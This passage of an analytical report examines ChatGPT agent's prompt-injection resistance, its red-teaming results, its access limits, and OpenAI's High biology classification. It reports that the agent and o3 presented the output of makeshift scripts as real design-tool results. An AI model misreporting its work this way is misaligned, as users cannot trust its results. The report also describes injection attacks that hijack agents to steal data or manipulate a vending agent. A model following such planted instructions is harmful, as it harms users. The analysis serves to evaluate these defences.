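This result casts doubt on the 2025 scores. OpenAI based at least some of ChatGPT agent's harder test cases on what human red-teamers found. If human testers missed most of the workable attacks on GPT-5.1, they probably missed many on the earlier agent too. GPT-Red could break nearly every model OpenAI tried it on, up to and including GPT-5.5. OpenAI does not say whether ChatGPT agent's model was among them, but there is little reason to think it would have done better. The 95% score for stray instructions would almost certainly have been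 lower against an attacker this strong.

### Resistance in late 2026

OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6, and earlier versions of the attacker to train every production model since GPT-5.3. The most quoted result is that GPT-5.6 Sol fails on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections. Direct injections come from the user, so that rate has little to do with the restaurant comment or the malicious email. For indirect injections, which a stranger plants, TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) gives an average success rate of 3.77% against GPT-5.6 Sol, about 75 times the direct rate.

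OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, resisted 99.79% of indirect attacks, up from 96.23% for GPT-5.6 Sol, so the failure rate fell about eighteenfold. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports the October results for GPT-6 Sol, a related model. It failed nearly fourteen times as often as Astra, assuming that OpenAI used the same test for both.

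| Model | Direct attacks resisted | Indirect attacks resisted |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 99.95% | 96.23% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 99.99% | 99.79% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 99.99% | 97.13% |

These figures are not comparable with ChatGPT agent's 67% or 99.5%, because the attacks and the scoring are different. OpenAI has also dropped two older injection tests, one of them for connectors, because recent models score almost perfectly on them. No single test measures the improvement since ChatGPT agent, but it must be large, because Astra resists nearly all attacks from GPT-Red, a far stronger attacker than the ones OpenAI had in 2025.

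The internal scores probably overstate the newer models' resistance somewhat. OpenAI trains its models against GPT-Red and then grades them with GPT-Red's tests, so the models may resist that style of attack better than others. A separate test with Gray Swan, a company that specialises in attacking AI systems, is a useful check. It used 1,810 selected attacks on agents that write code, call tools or operate a computer. With up to 15 attempts per scenario, attackers had an estimated 8.5% chance of at least one success against Astra with its safeguards enabled, compared with 27.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol.

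OpenAI also tested Astra on a simulated message board full of instructions to misbehave, for example by disclosing private information. OpenAI had repeatedly revised the test to tempt models to contact other agents. GPT-5.6 Sol engaged with the board in 84% of runs and followed the instructions in 52%. Astra engaged with it in 27% of runs and never followed the instructions.

Anthropic has reported even better results for Claude Opus 5. According to The Decoder, attacks on its browser agent failed in all 129 test scenarios, and attackers in a Gray Swan test succeeded 2.0% of the time after 15 attempts. Astra's rate was 8.5%, but the two companies may have used different versions of the test. Even with no successful attacks in 129 scenarios, the true attack success rate could be a little over 2% (at the 95% confidence level), and future attackers may try methods the scenarios do not include.

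Newer models do not always resist attacks better than older ones. In 2025, ChatGPT agent did worse than its predecessor on the attacks that matter most. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that OpenAI saw resistance to jailbreaks get worse in the models it released in November and adjusted their refusals to compensate. A jailbreak is an attack by the user, though, so this does not show that GPT-6.2 is weaker against planted instructions.

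Whole systems also remain easier to break than one would expect from the best model scores. OpenAI let GPT-Red attack Vendy, an AI agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practising on a simulation, GPT-Red achieved all three of its goals against the real agent. It got an expensive item marked down to 50 cents, had Vendy order a new item worth more than $100 and offer it at that price too, and cancelled another customer's order. OpenAI disclosed the weaknesses, and as of July 2026 it was still testing new safeguards.

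Even at Astra's 99.79%, about one attack in 476 succeeds. An attacker who used equally effective injections against 10,000 agents could expect about 21 to succeed, before accounting for monitors and confirmations. The consequences for those 21 users depend on what their agents can access. TechRepublic advises companies to give an agent only the access its task requires and to keep human approval for payments and data exports.

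## How did the findings shape access to users' accounts and files?

OpenAI limited ChatGPT agent's access to users' accounts and files. The agent could read connected accounts but not change them, it could not use ChatGPT's memory, its terminal had limited internet access, and the user had to supervise some tasks. Most of these limits make sense as defences against prompt injection, but it is harder to establish that the red-teamers' findings led to them. In the system card, OpenAI says that human red teaming "informed" its injection defences during development, but it does not link any specific limit to a specific finding.

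An agent on the open web will always read some text written by strangers, so the limits mostly apply to the later steps of an attack: reaching private data, sending it out, or acting on a website.

### Connectors and logins

Connectors could only read data, so a planted instruction could not make the Gmail connector forward an email to a stranger. The instruction could still make the agent read the email and send its contents out through the browser, as in the restaurant example.

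OpenAI does not say in the launch post that it made connectors read-only for safety. ChatGPT already used connectors to find information for its answers, so the agent may have inherited the limit.

The user had to log in through the agent's browser before the agent could act on such a site. Because cookies could keep the session open, the user made this decision once per site rather than for each action. Someone who logged in to a webmail site on Monday to send one message might still be logged in on Friday, when the agent came across a malicious page during a different task.

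In what OpenAI called takeover mode, the user controlled the browser and the model did not see what they typed, so an attacker could not trick it into revealing a password entered this way. OpenAI says it did not collect or store this input either. The account was still exposed once the user handed back control, because the agent worked inside the logged-in session and an attacker who could steer it did not need the password. CAISI's attack, for example, could impersonate users on websites where they were logged in.

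The agent's screenshots also showed whatever was on the page after the handover. According to OpenAI, the screenshots stayed in the conversation history until the user deleted the chat, and the company then had up to 90 days to remove them from its systems. Users could delete all browsing data and log the agent out of every site with a single control.

### Memory, the terminal and blocked sites

OpenAI disabled memory, the ChatGPT feature that carries details about a user from one chat to another, for the agent because an attacker might use a planted instruction to extract data from it. With memory on, even a user who had connected no accounts would have had data an attacker could steal. Disabling it should also have stopped attackers from planting false memories that would influence later chats, although OpenAI does not give this as a reason.

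OpenAI made it harder to send data out through the terminal by allowing only GET requests, the kind a browser makes to fetch a page. The terminal could use them only to download images or certain datasets, such as commonly used government ones, and associated information. The limit on what it could fetch probably mattered more than the limit on request type, since a GET request can also carry information to the server that receives it. Both browsers could still visit most of the web, so an attacker could try to send data out through them instead.

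OpenAI also kept a list of blocked websites, which the agent skipped whether it was using the browser or a connector. OpenAI describes some of these sites as associated with harmful or illicit activities, so the list was partly meant to restrain users. The list was probably a weak defence against prompt injection, because an attacker can set up a new site that isn't on the list yet or plant a comment on a respectable one.

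### Watch Mode, confirmations and advice

Watch Mode required the user to supervise the agent. It switched on when the agent used its visual browser in a sensitive context, such as a logged-in email or bank account, and stayed on for the rest of the task. If the user became inactive or left the conversation, the agent paused.

As OpenAI describes it, Watch Mode depended on the visual browser. An agent that read the same inbox through the Gmail connector apparently would not have triggered it, so the user could have left the agent unattended. Users could also schedule a finished task to repeat daily, weekly or monthly, and a task that needed only connectors and public websites may have run with nobody watching.

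Even a user who is present may not notice one odd page among dozens. When OpenAI released a similar agent in its Atlas browser in October 2025, Willison complained that the main defence seemed to be expecting the user to watch the agent carefully at all times.

Confirmations required less of the user, but they depended on the model, which OpenAI had trained to request them before taking actions with effects in the outside world. An attacker who had manipulated the model might also have prevented those requests. The read-only connectors, terminal limits and absence of memory did not have this weakness if OpenAI enforced them in software, as its descriptions suggest.

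OpenAI also advised users to enable only the connectors that a task required, to log out of sensitive sites afterwards and to avoid open-ended requests such as "Check my email and handle everything." Disconnecting an account works because the agent can no longer reach its data. In the earlier count, a user with Gmail, Google Drive and GitHub connected faced twelve possible routes for a theft. With only Gmail connected, the same user would face four. But users would have to change their settings from one task to the next, which few are likely to do.

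Almost none of these measures would have reliably stopped the theft in the restaurant example, where the user wants the agent to read email and browse the web. Unless the agent asked for confirmation before submitting the code, the user depended on the model's training and OpenAI's automated monitors.

### How the controls performed in tests

OpenAI published test results for confirmations and refusals, but none for Watch Mode, the terminal limits or the list of blocked sites.

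| What OpenAI tested | ChatGPT agent | Operator 4o | Operator o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking for confirmation before a relevant action | 91.0% | 90.8% | 92.1% |
| Asking before a financial transaction | 100% | Not given | Not given |
| Asking before changing permissions, for example on a shared document | 100% | Not given | Not given |
| Asking before sending a high-stakes message | 99.9% | Not given | Not given |
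| Not sharing sensitive data by mistake (manual test) | 8 of 8 | Not given | Not given |
| Refusing high-stakes financial tasks, such as account transfers | 89% | 92% | 98% |
| Refusing other forbidden financial tasks, such as gambling | 97% | Not given | Not given |
| Refusing tasks that invade someone's privacy | 98.5% | Not given | Not given |
| Refusing to make high-stakes decisions about people from sensitive data (manual test) | 10 of 10 | Not given | Not given |

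The confirmation scores are reassuring about the agent's own mistakes, but OpenAI does not say that any of these tests included planted instructions. The 100% score for financial transactions may therefore not hold for an agent that an attacker has hijacked.

The eight manual privacy tests used tasks with a high risk of oversharing, and the agent passed a test if it did not mistakenly share the data without the user's confirmation. Eight tests would expose a glaring problem, but passing all of them doesn't rule out a fairly common one. An agent that failed 30% of such tasks would still pass all eight about 6% of the time.

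The agent did worst on high-stakes financial tasks, failing to refuse 11% of them, compared with 8% for Operator 4o and 2% for Operator o3. OpenAI does not give the number of cases. The gap between the agent and Operator o3 would be statistically significant with about 60 cases per model, so it is probably real unless the test was very small. The gap between the agent and Operator 4o would need more than 700 cases per model to be significant. OpenAI does not explain the decline. Training the model to complete a wider range of tasks may have made it less likely to refuse these, but that is a guess.

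OpenAI forbids the agent from gambling or transferring money between accounts. People who ask for a transfer are usually doing nothing wrong, so the rule mainly protects them from an expensive mistake. If the agent wrongly agreed to a transfer, it would probably still ask for confirmation, and Watch Mode should already be on at the bank's website. These checks might also stop a transfer that an attacker requested, which makes the 89% less alarming than it would be on its own.

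### Extra controls for companies

OpenAI gave the owners of Enterprise workspaces controls that individual subscribers did not have. The agent was off by default in these workspaces. Owners could turn it on, limit it to employees with certain roles, and choose which apps (then called connectors) were available. They could also ask OpenAI to block a single web address or a whole domain, including its subdomains.

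The agent could not use synced apps, which are services such as Google Drive whose contents ChatGPT indexes in advance so that it can draw on them quickly. However, OpenAI says the agent could still get at the data if the user's company had enabled Google Drive for ordinary chat and deep research. Administrators had to close off that access separately.

Companies also had limited ability to investigate an incident. OpenAI's compliance logs included conversations in which someone used the agent, but not the agent's actions, such as what it did on its virtual computer or which apps it called. An administrator who suspected a theft could have read the employee's request in those logs but could not have seen which sites the agent had visited.

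### Which limits came from red teaming?

Some of the limits existed before ChatGPT agent. Operator already had Watch Mode, and OpenAI compared the agent's confirmations with Operator's in its tests. The agent's red-teamers did not inspire these protections, though they may have persuaded OpenAI to keep or adjust them.

The limits on memory and the terminal are more likely to have come from the findings. OpenAI lists both as defences against prompt injection, and its internal red-teamers were looking for injections that could extract data. The agent's weak scores on data theft would also have been a good reason for caution. Still, a competent engineer could have foreseen both dangers without a red team, and OpenAI does not say when it adopted the limits or what they were before testing.

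OpenAI says it is withholding "specific attack details and mitigation updates" to avoid helping future attackers. This implies that it changed some defences during the work, but those changes may not have included any of the restrictions it made public. The clearest example of an outside finding leading to a change in the agent is the repair of two software flaws that CAISI found, and that repair did not affect which accounts or files the agent could use.

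OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published three weeks after the agent's launch, gives much more specific evidence about connectors. Two outside groups had spent two weeks attacking ChatGPT's connectors and the protections around them. They tested the system, not just the model, and reported 47 findings, 10 of which OpenAI considered notable issues. OpenAI then changed its safeguards and how it handled connectors before releasing GPT-5, and planned more work on other risks.

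Red teaming had therefore led to changes in how ChatGPT handled connectors by early August, though it isn't clear that it had done so in July. ChatGPT agent may also have benefited, since it used ChatGPT's connectors, but OpenAI does not say so. Nor does OpenAI explain what made the ten issues notable or how many of them it had fixed by the release. The other 37 findings may have been minor, duplicates or mistaken. The system card for ChatGPT agent contains no comparable count.

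OpenAI says that once GPT-5 had used a connector, its browsing tool could open only cached (previously saved) copies of web pages. Opening a cached copy does not contact the live site, so an attacker who controls the site receives no stolen data, even if the model has followed a planted instruction.

An agent that followed that rule would lose much of its usefulness. After checking a user's calendar, for example, it needs a live website to find out whether a restaurant has a free table and to book it. GPT-5 could answer many questions from saved pages, but ChatGPT agent was meant to carry out tasks. This is probably why OpenAI relied so heavily on supervision and confirmations for the agent, although OpenAI does not make the comparison itself.

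### What happened to the limits

OpenAI wrote that it might revisit several launch restrictions, namely Watch Mode, the terminal limits and the ban on memory. It said the decision on Watch Mode would depend on other protections and on experience with real users. The agent's own release notes cover only its launch and its extension to Enterprise and Edu customers. Later changes came in ChatGPT as a whole and in the products that followed the agent, and OpenAI's general release notes give dates for the main ones.

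| Date in 2026 | Change | Launch limit affected |
|---|---|---|
| 27 March | Updated Box, Notion, Linear and Dropbox apps can write as well as read, where supported | Read-only connectors |
| 8 April | Outlook apps can send email from shared mailboxes and change shared calendars | Read-only connectors |
| 8 June | Users on most paid plans can send Gmail or Outlook messages from within a chat | Read-only connectors |
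| 18 June | Users can choose when ChatGPT asks before using an app | Confirmations |
| 9 July | ChatGPT Work launches | Watch Mode and login by takeover |
| 25 August | ChatGPT Work can use some websites that require a login | Login by takeover |

It is unclear whether ChatGPT agent could ever use the new write actions, since its help page continued to describe apps as sources of data for research. For ChatGPT generally, write actions removed an obstacle to data theft. A mailbox connection that can also send email combines untrusted text, private data and a way to send that data to an attacker, all without a browser.

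OpenAI has replaced the fixed limit with permissions. For messages sent from a chat, ChatGPT writes a draft and the user decides whether to send it. For apps in general, OpenAI tells users that ChatGPT may ask for approval before reading information as well as before acting. An approval request before reading could stop a theft earlier than the agent's confirmations, which covered only actions with outside effects.

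Such prompts protect only people who keep them switched on and read them. By September 2026, the default setting allowed low-risk actions without asking. OpenAI reported then that more than 70% of people using its health feature let ChatGPT use their connected health data without asking each time. Administrators can go further and choose "Never ask" for some apps, according to OpenAI's *Admin controls, security, and compliance for plugins and apps*. OpenAI has also become somewhat less cautious about money than it was originally. Its *Connected apps in ChatGPT* refers to "financial actions" that some plugins (packages of apps and instructions) offer to adults with American accounts.

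**Memory.** OpenAI's release notes up to the end of October 2026 do not announce the return of memory to ChatGPT agent. The agent in OpenAI's Atlas browser, however, could use "browser memories", which were summaries of pages the user had visited. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Atlas data controls and privacy* describes these as optional, with filters meant to keep out details such as bank account numbers and medical records. Dots, the always-on agents OpenAI introduced in September 2026, also have memory.

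Memory has also become a more attractive target for thieves because it may now include details from the user's email. In July 2025, when OpenAI kept the agent from accessing memory, the stored details came mostly from chats. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* lists content from connected apps, such as Gmail, among the sources memory can draw on.

Atlas made logging in less of a barrier because its agent worked in the user's own browser and could use sites where the user was already signed in. To compensate, OpenAI removed other abilities. According to OpenAI's *Using Ask ChatGPT sidebar and ChatGPT Agent on Atlas*, the agent could not run code in the browser, download files or install extensions, and users could run it in a logged-out mode. Axios' *What to know about Atlas, OpenAI's new web browser* (2025) reports that users could also choose for each site whether the agent logged in. A browser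 notice warned users that attackers might still get through and act as them on logged-in sites.

ChatGPT Work began with a stricter rule than ChatGPT agent had. In July 2026, according to OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*, its remote browser worked only on public pages and stopped if a site required a password or a payment. OpenAI reversed this within seven weeks. The later version of the document describes a secure form in which users type their username and password. The form hides both from the model, and a second model checks the login request for signs of phishing before the user sees it.

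That check improves on takeover mode as OpenAI described it in 2025, because a fake login page could have fooled the user as well as the agent. The session still stays open for later tasks until it expires or the user clears it. Notebookcheck also points out that the session remains on a computer at OpenAI, although OpenAI says it does not store the password. Manual takeover could also be unreliable. MacStories' *Hands-On with ChatGPT Work’s New Cloud Browser Feature* reports that the browser sometimes asked for a manual takeover when the interface had frozen.

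OpenAI has largely stopped requiring users to watch the agent and now lets it work in the background. In Atlas, the agent still paused on certain sensitive sites, such as those of financial institutions, to make sure the user was watching. ChatGPT Work can continue after the user closes the computer or turns off the phone, and stops only when it needs information, a login or a confirmation. OpenAI now advertises that users can "step away" from tasks on signed-in websites, where Watch Mode would once have paused the agent if the user left.

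Website controls have become stricter in one respect. ChatGPT agent could visit any site that was not on the blocklist, but Work's browser by default asks the user before opening a new site. An attacker who wants data sent to an unfamiliar address therefore has to get past the user as well as the model. Users can instead let ChatGPT approve sites that seem safe. They can also allow every site, but OpenAI advises against it.

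Work can also start a task when a new Gmail message arrives. A malicious email may therefore start the agent if it meets the conditions the user has set, whereas an attacker targeting ChatGPT agent had to wait for the user to give it a task that involved reading the email. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Work and Codex* says that the usual app permissions and approval requirements still apply. Administrators of Enterprise and Edu workspaces must switch the feature on before employees can use it.

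**Company defaults.** Companies no longer have to enable ChatGPT Work. From 23 July 2026 it was on for members unless an owner or administrator turned it off, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu release notes*. The old rule about synced apps no longer serves a purpose, because OpenAI ended syncing for individual users in August and administrator-managed syncing by 16 October. Apps now fetch files from the original service when ChatGPT needs them, within the employee's existing permissions. Some companies can further limit what ChatGPT reads from Google Drive, Teams and Outlook.

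OpenAI's models of late 2026 resist far more prompt injection attacks than those of 2025, which may justify some of this loosening. OpenAI has not published any test result that it used to decide when it could lift a particular limit. Some of the limits it relaxed worked even when the model failed, so users now depend more on the model's judgement and on their own attention to approval requests.

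OpenAI offers Lockdown Mode, an optional setting that reduces the risk of data theft through prompt injection by restricting ChatGPT's access to the web and outside services. OpenAI extended it to all logged-in users on 4 June 2026. While ChatGPT agent was available, Lockdown Mode restricted agent mode, live browsing, deep research and file downloads.

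## Why did OpenAI treat the agent as highly capable in biology?

OpenAI applied its strictest biological safeguards to ChatGPT agent without showing that the agent was dangerous enough to need them. The company reasoned that its earlier models had already come close to the threshold for these safeguards, that the agent was somewhat better than they were, and that a series of small improvements would eventually put a model over it. Testers found the agent slightly better than o3, nearly all of the improvement being in finding and combining published information. The difference was so small that one could ask why OpenAI had not applied the same safeguards when it released o3.

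### The threshold and who applies it

The Preparedness Framework is OpenAI's policy for tracking severe risks and deciding which safeguards a model needs. According to OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025), published a month before the agent's release, a model has High capability if it could meaningfully assist novices who have basic relevant training, enabling them to create biological or chemical threats. OpenAI currently reserves the next level, Critical, for a model that could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or complete the whole engineering cycle without human intervention.

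The Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from different parts of OpenAI, administers the framework with the company's safety teams. Before a high-risk launch, the group weighs the remaining risk and the strength of the safeguards, then advises OpenAI's leadership on whether to go ahead. A committee of the board oversees these decisions. The group recommended treating ChatGPT agent as High, and OpenAI did so, based partly on evidence from outside testers.

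OpenAI could launch the agent despite its High label because the framework allows release once the company is confident that it has reduced the risk enough. For the agent, this meant training it to refuse harmful requests, monitoring its biology-related traffic and banning abusive users.

In June 2025, OpenAI placed o3 below the High threshold and said it expected upcoming models to reach it. In July, OpenAI wrote that it had no "definitive evidence" that the agent could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, but that its previous models were already "on the cusp" of High. It argued that recent improvements, though each might look minor, could together take a model over the threshold. The classification also covers chemistry, but OpenAI focused its tests on biology because biological threats can be more severe.

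If the agent was only slightly better than a model just below the threshold for high capability, the two posed nearly the same risk, even though OpenAI labeled them differently. But waiting for proof could mean acting too late. OpenAI had written in June that it would be unacceptable to wait and see whether a biological attack occurred before deciding how strong the safeguards should be. It also conceded that its assessments relied on assumptions about weapon-making that are hard to test.

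### Troubleshooting in the laboratory

OpenAI believes that one of the main obstacles for a novice is laboratory skill. This includes practical know-how that people rarely write down (tacit knowledge) and the ability to work out why an experiment has failed. Three of OpenAI's tests covered these skills and compared the models with human experts.

For the protocol test, OpenAI converted 108 multiple-choice questions from the research organisation FutureHouse into short-answer questions, which are harder. Each question describes a published laboratory procedure with a serious error inserted and the bad result that follows, and the answer must explain how to fix the procedure. Nineteen scientists with PhDs and over a year of laboratory experience answered the questions for comparison. OpenAI reports that the agent scored highest of the models but below the median scientist's 42% and the 54%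 it calls the experts' consensus score. With 108 questions, a score near 40% has a margin of error of about nine points either way, so a narrow lead over o3 could easily be due to chance.

OpenAI had earlier reported that o3 scored 43% on the same test, just above the median scientist. After OpenAI removed more contaminated results, o3's score fell below the median. An error like this can change the conclusion about whether a model has reached expert level.

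The tacit-knowledge test consists of multiple-choice questions that OpenAI wrote with Gryphon Scientific, a consultancy with experience of dangerous pathogens. Some questions have answers that only people who have tried a procedure are likely to know. Others would require knowing researchers in the field or tracking them down. The agent scored above 63%, the score of an expert at the 80th percentile, but below 80%, the score that the experts' most common answers would have earned. Every other model in the comparison also scored between those two figures. OpenAI has since said that the test has 60 questions, so the two scores are only about ten questions apart.

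The helpful-only version of the agent, with browsing switched on, scored no higher than earlier models on the virology test. SecureBio supplied the test's 350 unpublished questions about troubleshooting laboratory experiments. All the models beat the human average of 40%, including GPT-4o, released in 2024. OpenAI classified none of the earlier models as High, so beating the human average was evidently not enough for that label.

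A fourth test required long answers about five stages of creating a biological threat, from the first idea to release. A model graded the answers, after OpenAI had checked its grading against a biosecurity expert's. The agent and o3 with browsing both scored above 20% at every stage. OpenAI takes this as a sign that models with browsing can combine relevant information across the whole process. But 20% is a low score, and the result doesn't distinguish the agent from o3.

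It would be hard to justify treating the agent, but not o3, as highly capable in biology based on these four tests alone.

### Finding and combining sources

SecureBio's testers found the clearest difference between the helpful-only agent and o3. They rated the two roughly level, except on tasks that required retrieving and analysing several sources. The agent did better on those tasks, and the testers thought this ability would be particularly useful to a malicious actor.

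The best numerical evidence comes from World-Class Biology, a set of SecureBio questions about knowledge that only a few specialists have. SecureBio picked ten questions that o3 usually got wrong and that depend mainly on searching the literature, for example because the answer appears in a single publication. The agent answered four correctly, while o3 averaged 1.5 over ten runs. A model no better than o3 would get at least four right about 5% of the time, so the result is suggestive but far from conclusive. Choosing questions that o3 had failed also slightly favoured the agent, since some of o3's failures may have been bad luck.

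Two SecureBio virologists, with six and ten years of laboratory experience with dangerous human viruses, also spent about ten hours testing the agent by hand. They found that its citations and links were more accurate than those of earlier models, which made obscure publications easier to reach. The agent could also handle several related requests in one exchange, combining background knowledge with experimental design and practical help. SecureBio's red-teamers judged it more accurate than o3 at identifying the most effective ways to cause harm. These opinions are based on a few sessions and have no scores behind them, but they agree with the literature test.

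Searching did not, however, help the agent with hard practical questions in virology. SecureBio gave it 25 questions from its Virology Capabilities Test, which covers practical laboratory problems. Fifteen were hard questions that o3 had answered correctly in at most three of ten runs, and ten were controls that o3 always got right. Like o3, the agent answered the controls correctly and failed the hard questions. This matches OpenAI's own virology result. Searching probably didn't help because much of this practical knowledge isn't written down anywhere an agent could find it.

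For its remaining question tests, SecureBio chose ten questions each from two unpublished sets, one on dangerous human pathogens and one on molecular biology. The agent's behaviour apparently changed during the testing. It stopped working through long chains of searching, reasoning and running code, and began to answer after one step of about 15 seconds. Its scores fell below o3's.

The agent lost its advantage when it stopped using its tools, which supports the idea that the advantage came from how it used them. The mishap also spoiled the results on the pathogen questions, which were among the most relevant to OpenAI's decision. OpenAI does not report that SecureBio repeated those questions.

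### Using other tools

Besides searching, the agent could run code and operate other software. SecureBio tested it on three tasks that used these abilities, with mixed results. On a coding task that involved designing DNA fragments for a common laboratory technique, the agent got a perfect score in nearly every run, though OpenAI gives no score for o3. On a simulated task about obtaining a pathogen, it partly succeeded and got past an error that had caused problems for earlier models.

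The third task required the agent to use a biological design program. The agent could not install or run it, so it wrote substitute scripts and presented their output as results from the real program. o3 had done the same after similar failures. An admission of failure would have been more useful to someone relying on the agent, because they may not discover a false result until much later in the work.

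OpenAI's seven individual experts also found the agent weaker at this kind of work. They rated its average performance as equal to a subject-matter expert's on tasks that mainly required knowledge, such as explaining or troubleshooting a protocol. But when it had to act, for example by working with design tools, it gave incomplete responses and had technical glitches. Merging deep research and Operator had therefore made the agent better at reading the biological literature, but it could not yet carry out computational biology reliably.

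### Who would have benefited

The seven experts gave the agent an average of about 7.7 on a scale of 1 to 10 for success on the tasks they attempted. OpenAI publishes no matching figure for o3, so the score can't be used to measure how much the agent had improved. It also combines the agent's stronger knowledge work with its weaker agentic work.

In their written assessments, the experts thought the agent could greatly help some users, particularly graduate students and researchers from other fields who already had laboratory experience and judgement. It could reduce days of reading to minutes. An undergraduate with some biology would still need practical skills and the judgement to spot details the agent got wrong. The experts estimated that such errors could set back even a semi-experienced person by months and cost thousands of dollars. They were most worried about a resourceful, persistent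 novice.

How strongly this supports the High label depends on who counts as a novice. OpenAI's June definition refers to novices with "basic relevant training". If that includes graduate students who have worked in a laboratory but never with dangerous pathogens, the experts came close to saying that the agent met the threshold. If it means people who have taken only a few biology classes, the experts said that the agent would help them but also mislead them.

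OpenAI was also cautious because experts who worked with it on misuse scenarios identified a second danger, that a model might help trained biologists create, modify and deploy known threats. This danger lies outside the official High threshold, but OpenAI says it also protected against it before launch. Much of the evidence fits this danger better than the one the threshold covers, because trained people are better able to use a literature search and notice when the agent is wrong.

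Signature Science's experts found that, before OpenAI added safeguards, the agent summarised the published literature effectively but gave no significant help in designing new, feasible and dangerous threats beyond what existing resources offered. They rated none of the interactions as Critical. This is a good reason not to have rated the agent Critical, but it has little bearing on whether the agent was High, since High concerns help with known threats.

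### Had o3 already crossed the line?

Zach Stein-Perlman, who reviews AI companies' safety claims, agreed that the agent might be able to meaningfully help novices, but objected that OpenAI had never ruled this out for its earlier models. One of them, o3, had outperformed 94% of expert virologists on questions related to their own specialties, and OpenAI had not explained why o3 would not meaningfully help a novice. If he is right, OpenAI should have treated at least one earlier model as highly capable in biology.

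OpenAI's own results strongly support this argument. The agent did no better than earlier models in virology and scored in the same range on tacit knowledge. Its lead over o3 on the protocol test may have been due to chance. SecureBio did find an improvement, but mainly in literature search, and o3 could also browse the web.

The 2025 system card gives no score at which a model counts as High. By September 2026, OpenAI was publishing what it calls indicative thresholds, mostly based on the performance of an expert at about the 80th percentile. For the virology test, it adopted SecureBio's stricter scoring, under which the average expert gets 22.1% and the threshold is 31%. A model that beat 94% of virologists, as o3 did, would almost certainly pass, so o3 probably met one of the conditions that OpenAI now uses as a sign of High capability.

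The agent and o3 would each have met at most one of the three 2026 thresholds, because neither reached 54% on the protocol test or 80% on the tacit-knowledge test. This makes it hard to call OpenAI's classification of the agent too lax, but also hard to explain why OpenAI classified o3 differently.

In OpenAI's defence, outscoring 94% of virologists on a difficult virology quiz doesn't show that a model is a competent laboratory assistant, or that a novice could do the work with its help. o3 also had some protection while it remained below the high-capability threshold. OpenAI said in June 2025 that it had already put early versions of its biological safeguards on o3 and many other current models. The delay therefore probably mattered less than the capability labels suggest, although o3 did not get the full set of protections that OpenAI built for the agent.

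Stein-Perlman also pointed out a more lasting change: with ChatGPT agent, OpenAI's case for release depended on its safeguards for the first time. Until then, the company could say that its models were not capable enough to cause severe biological harm. Any weakness in the safeguards now mattered much more.

### The defence from OpenAI's staff

Two OpenAI employees defended the decision in public. In a Fortune article, *OpenAI warns that its new ChatGPT Agent has the ability to aid*, Nolan (2025) quotes Boaz Barak, a member of OpenAI's technical staff. Barak rejected the view that models only offer information anyone could find with a search engine. He wrote that this might have been true in 2024 but was "definitely not true today".

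The published tests support a weaker claim. The agent improved most clearly at finding and combining published sources, which a determined person could have done with a search engine and enough time. For new threats, Signature Science found that the agent gave no significant help beyond existing resources. But saving time and expertise can still help. A novice may never find the obscure paper that matters, or may not recognise it, and the experts thought the agent could do in minutes what would otherwise take days. Barak is right to reject "only search" if he means that the agent made a practical difference, but not if he means that the information was unavailable elsewhere.

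Nolan also reports Barak's view that an agent without safeguards could narrow the knowledge gap and offer advice closer to that of a subject-matter expert. The seven experts' ratings support this, at least for tasks that did not require the agent to use other software. Barak added that knowledge is a more important barrier in biology than in nuclear weapons, because biological materials are easier to get. OpenAI's June post makes the slightly more cautious claim that access to laboratories and sensitive materials remains a barrier, though not an absolute one.

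Barak said it would have been "deeply irresponsible" to release the model without comprehensive safeguards, though he did not claim to know that it was dangerous. Keren Gu, a safety researcher at OpenAI, likewise said the company had activated the safeguards without definitive evidence. This is the most defensible case for treating the agent as highly capable, because it requires only a reasonable chance of severe harm. Even if the chance that the agent met the threshold were, say, one in five, the possible harm would have been large enough to justify considerable inconvenience for honest biologists.

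OpenAI's quiz study of non-biologists used a pre-release version of the product, so it could not measure how much the unprotected, helpful-only model would have helped them. A direct test would have compared novices using that model with novices who had only ordinary resources, preferably on harmless laboratory work. In June, OpenAI said it was investing in laboratory studies of novices doing harmless substitute tasks, but its evidence for the agent includes none.

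### Praise for acting before proof

The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological dangers, welcomed the decision. In *ChatGPT Agent Setting Industry Leading Example for Biosecurity Safeguards*, Teran praised OpenAI for choosing the High classification without definitive evidence of risk and recommended that other developers do the same. Teran also praised the detailed system card and the use of outside red-teamers.

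The praise is fair in the case of the agent. OpenAI gave more weight to the qualitative reports from SecureBio and the experts than to the test scores, which were less worrying. It could have cited the flat virology score and the below-median protocol score to justify launching with weaker protections. It also published several results that made its decision to treat the agent as highly capable look less necessary.

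But the case for calling the decision proactive is weaker when the agent is compared with o3, and Teran does not discuss the individual test scores. A precautionary rule that applies whenever a model might plausibly meet the threshold should have applied to any model that raised the same doubts. OpenAI acted before it had proof, but it quite possibly had good reason to act sooner.

Teran left several practical questions open, including how well the safeguards would resist jailbreaks and how quickly OpenAI would notice a malicious user. The value of the classification depended on the answers, because the classification itself does not make anyone safer.

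### Later models

OpenAI has kept its leading models in the High category ever since. In August 2025, it treated the reasoning version of GPT-5 as High, comparing the model with ChatGPT agent. In 2026, it treated all three GPT-5.6 models (Sol, Terra and Luna) as High.

The High label has also spread to everyday chat. ChatGPT agent was available only to paying users, but in August 2026 OpenAI released an update with two new models, treated both as High, and made one of them the default for free users. This wider use makes the label, which once seemed exceptional, less informative and the reliability of the safeguards more important.

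OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, High in biology but not Critical. It tested the model with the three laboratory tests from 2025 and a newer one, TroubleshootingBench, which has 156 questions based on unpublished protocols that scientists had used. Because Astra refuses some dangerous questions, OpenAI also calculated an upper limit on its score by counting every refusal as a correct answer.

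| Test | Indicative threshold in 2026 | ChatGPT agent, 2025 | GPT-6 Astra | Astra, with refusals counted as correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 31% | No gain over earlier models | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Protocol troubleshooting | 54% | Below 42% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
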